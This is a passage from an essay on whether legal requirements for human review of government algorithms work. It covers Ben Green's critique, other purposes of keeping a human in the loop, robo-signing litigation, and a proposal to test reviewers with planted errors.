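The legal and policy scholar Ben Green argued in 2022 that requirements for human oversight can do more harm than good. He compared 41 policies on government use of algorithms with research on how people actually use algorithmic advice, and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies require. The policies then lend legitimacy to flawed systems, because an agency can say that a human makes the final decision. They also shift blame for mistakes from the officials who chose the system to the frontline worker who failed to overrule it.

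The experiments on reviewers support the first part of this argument. The second part depends on what agencies would do without the rules. If an agency would otherwise have rejected a faulty algorithm, a requirement for human oversight does harm by making the algorithm look acceptable. If the agency would have used it anyway, even a weak check may help a little.

One reply is that catching errors isn't the only reason to involve a person. The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list several others, including giving people someone who will hear them out, slowing a process down and making somebody answerable for the result. They criticize lawmakers for demanding a human in the loop without saying which of these purposes the human should serve. A caseworker who listens to an applicant may be valuable even if she rarely spots a faulty score. But an agency that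 justifies her role this way shouldn't also count her as a safeguard against faulty scores.

Robo-signing suggests another reply, which is that a legal duty to review can be useful even when the reviews are poor. The rule that someone with personal knowledge must swear to each affidavit did almost nothing to stop bad ones at the time. But it let a homeowner's lawyer question Stephan under oath about what he had checked, and his answers helped bring about a settlement paid by the banks, not the people who signed. The Uber drivers benefited from Article 22 in much the same way. This depends on outsiders being able to find out how the reviewers worked and having the money and patience to go to court, which few people will do over a $350 blood test.

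Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public should be able to examine and reject both the justification and the evidence before the system goes into use, he argues. Planted errors could supply some of that evidence. A regulator could require reviewers to catch a minimum share of them before accepting human review as a safeguard, and ask for a new test whenever the caseload grows or the AI changes.
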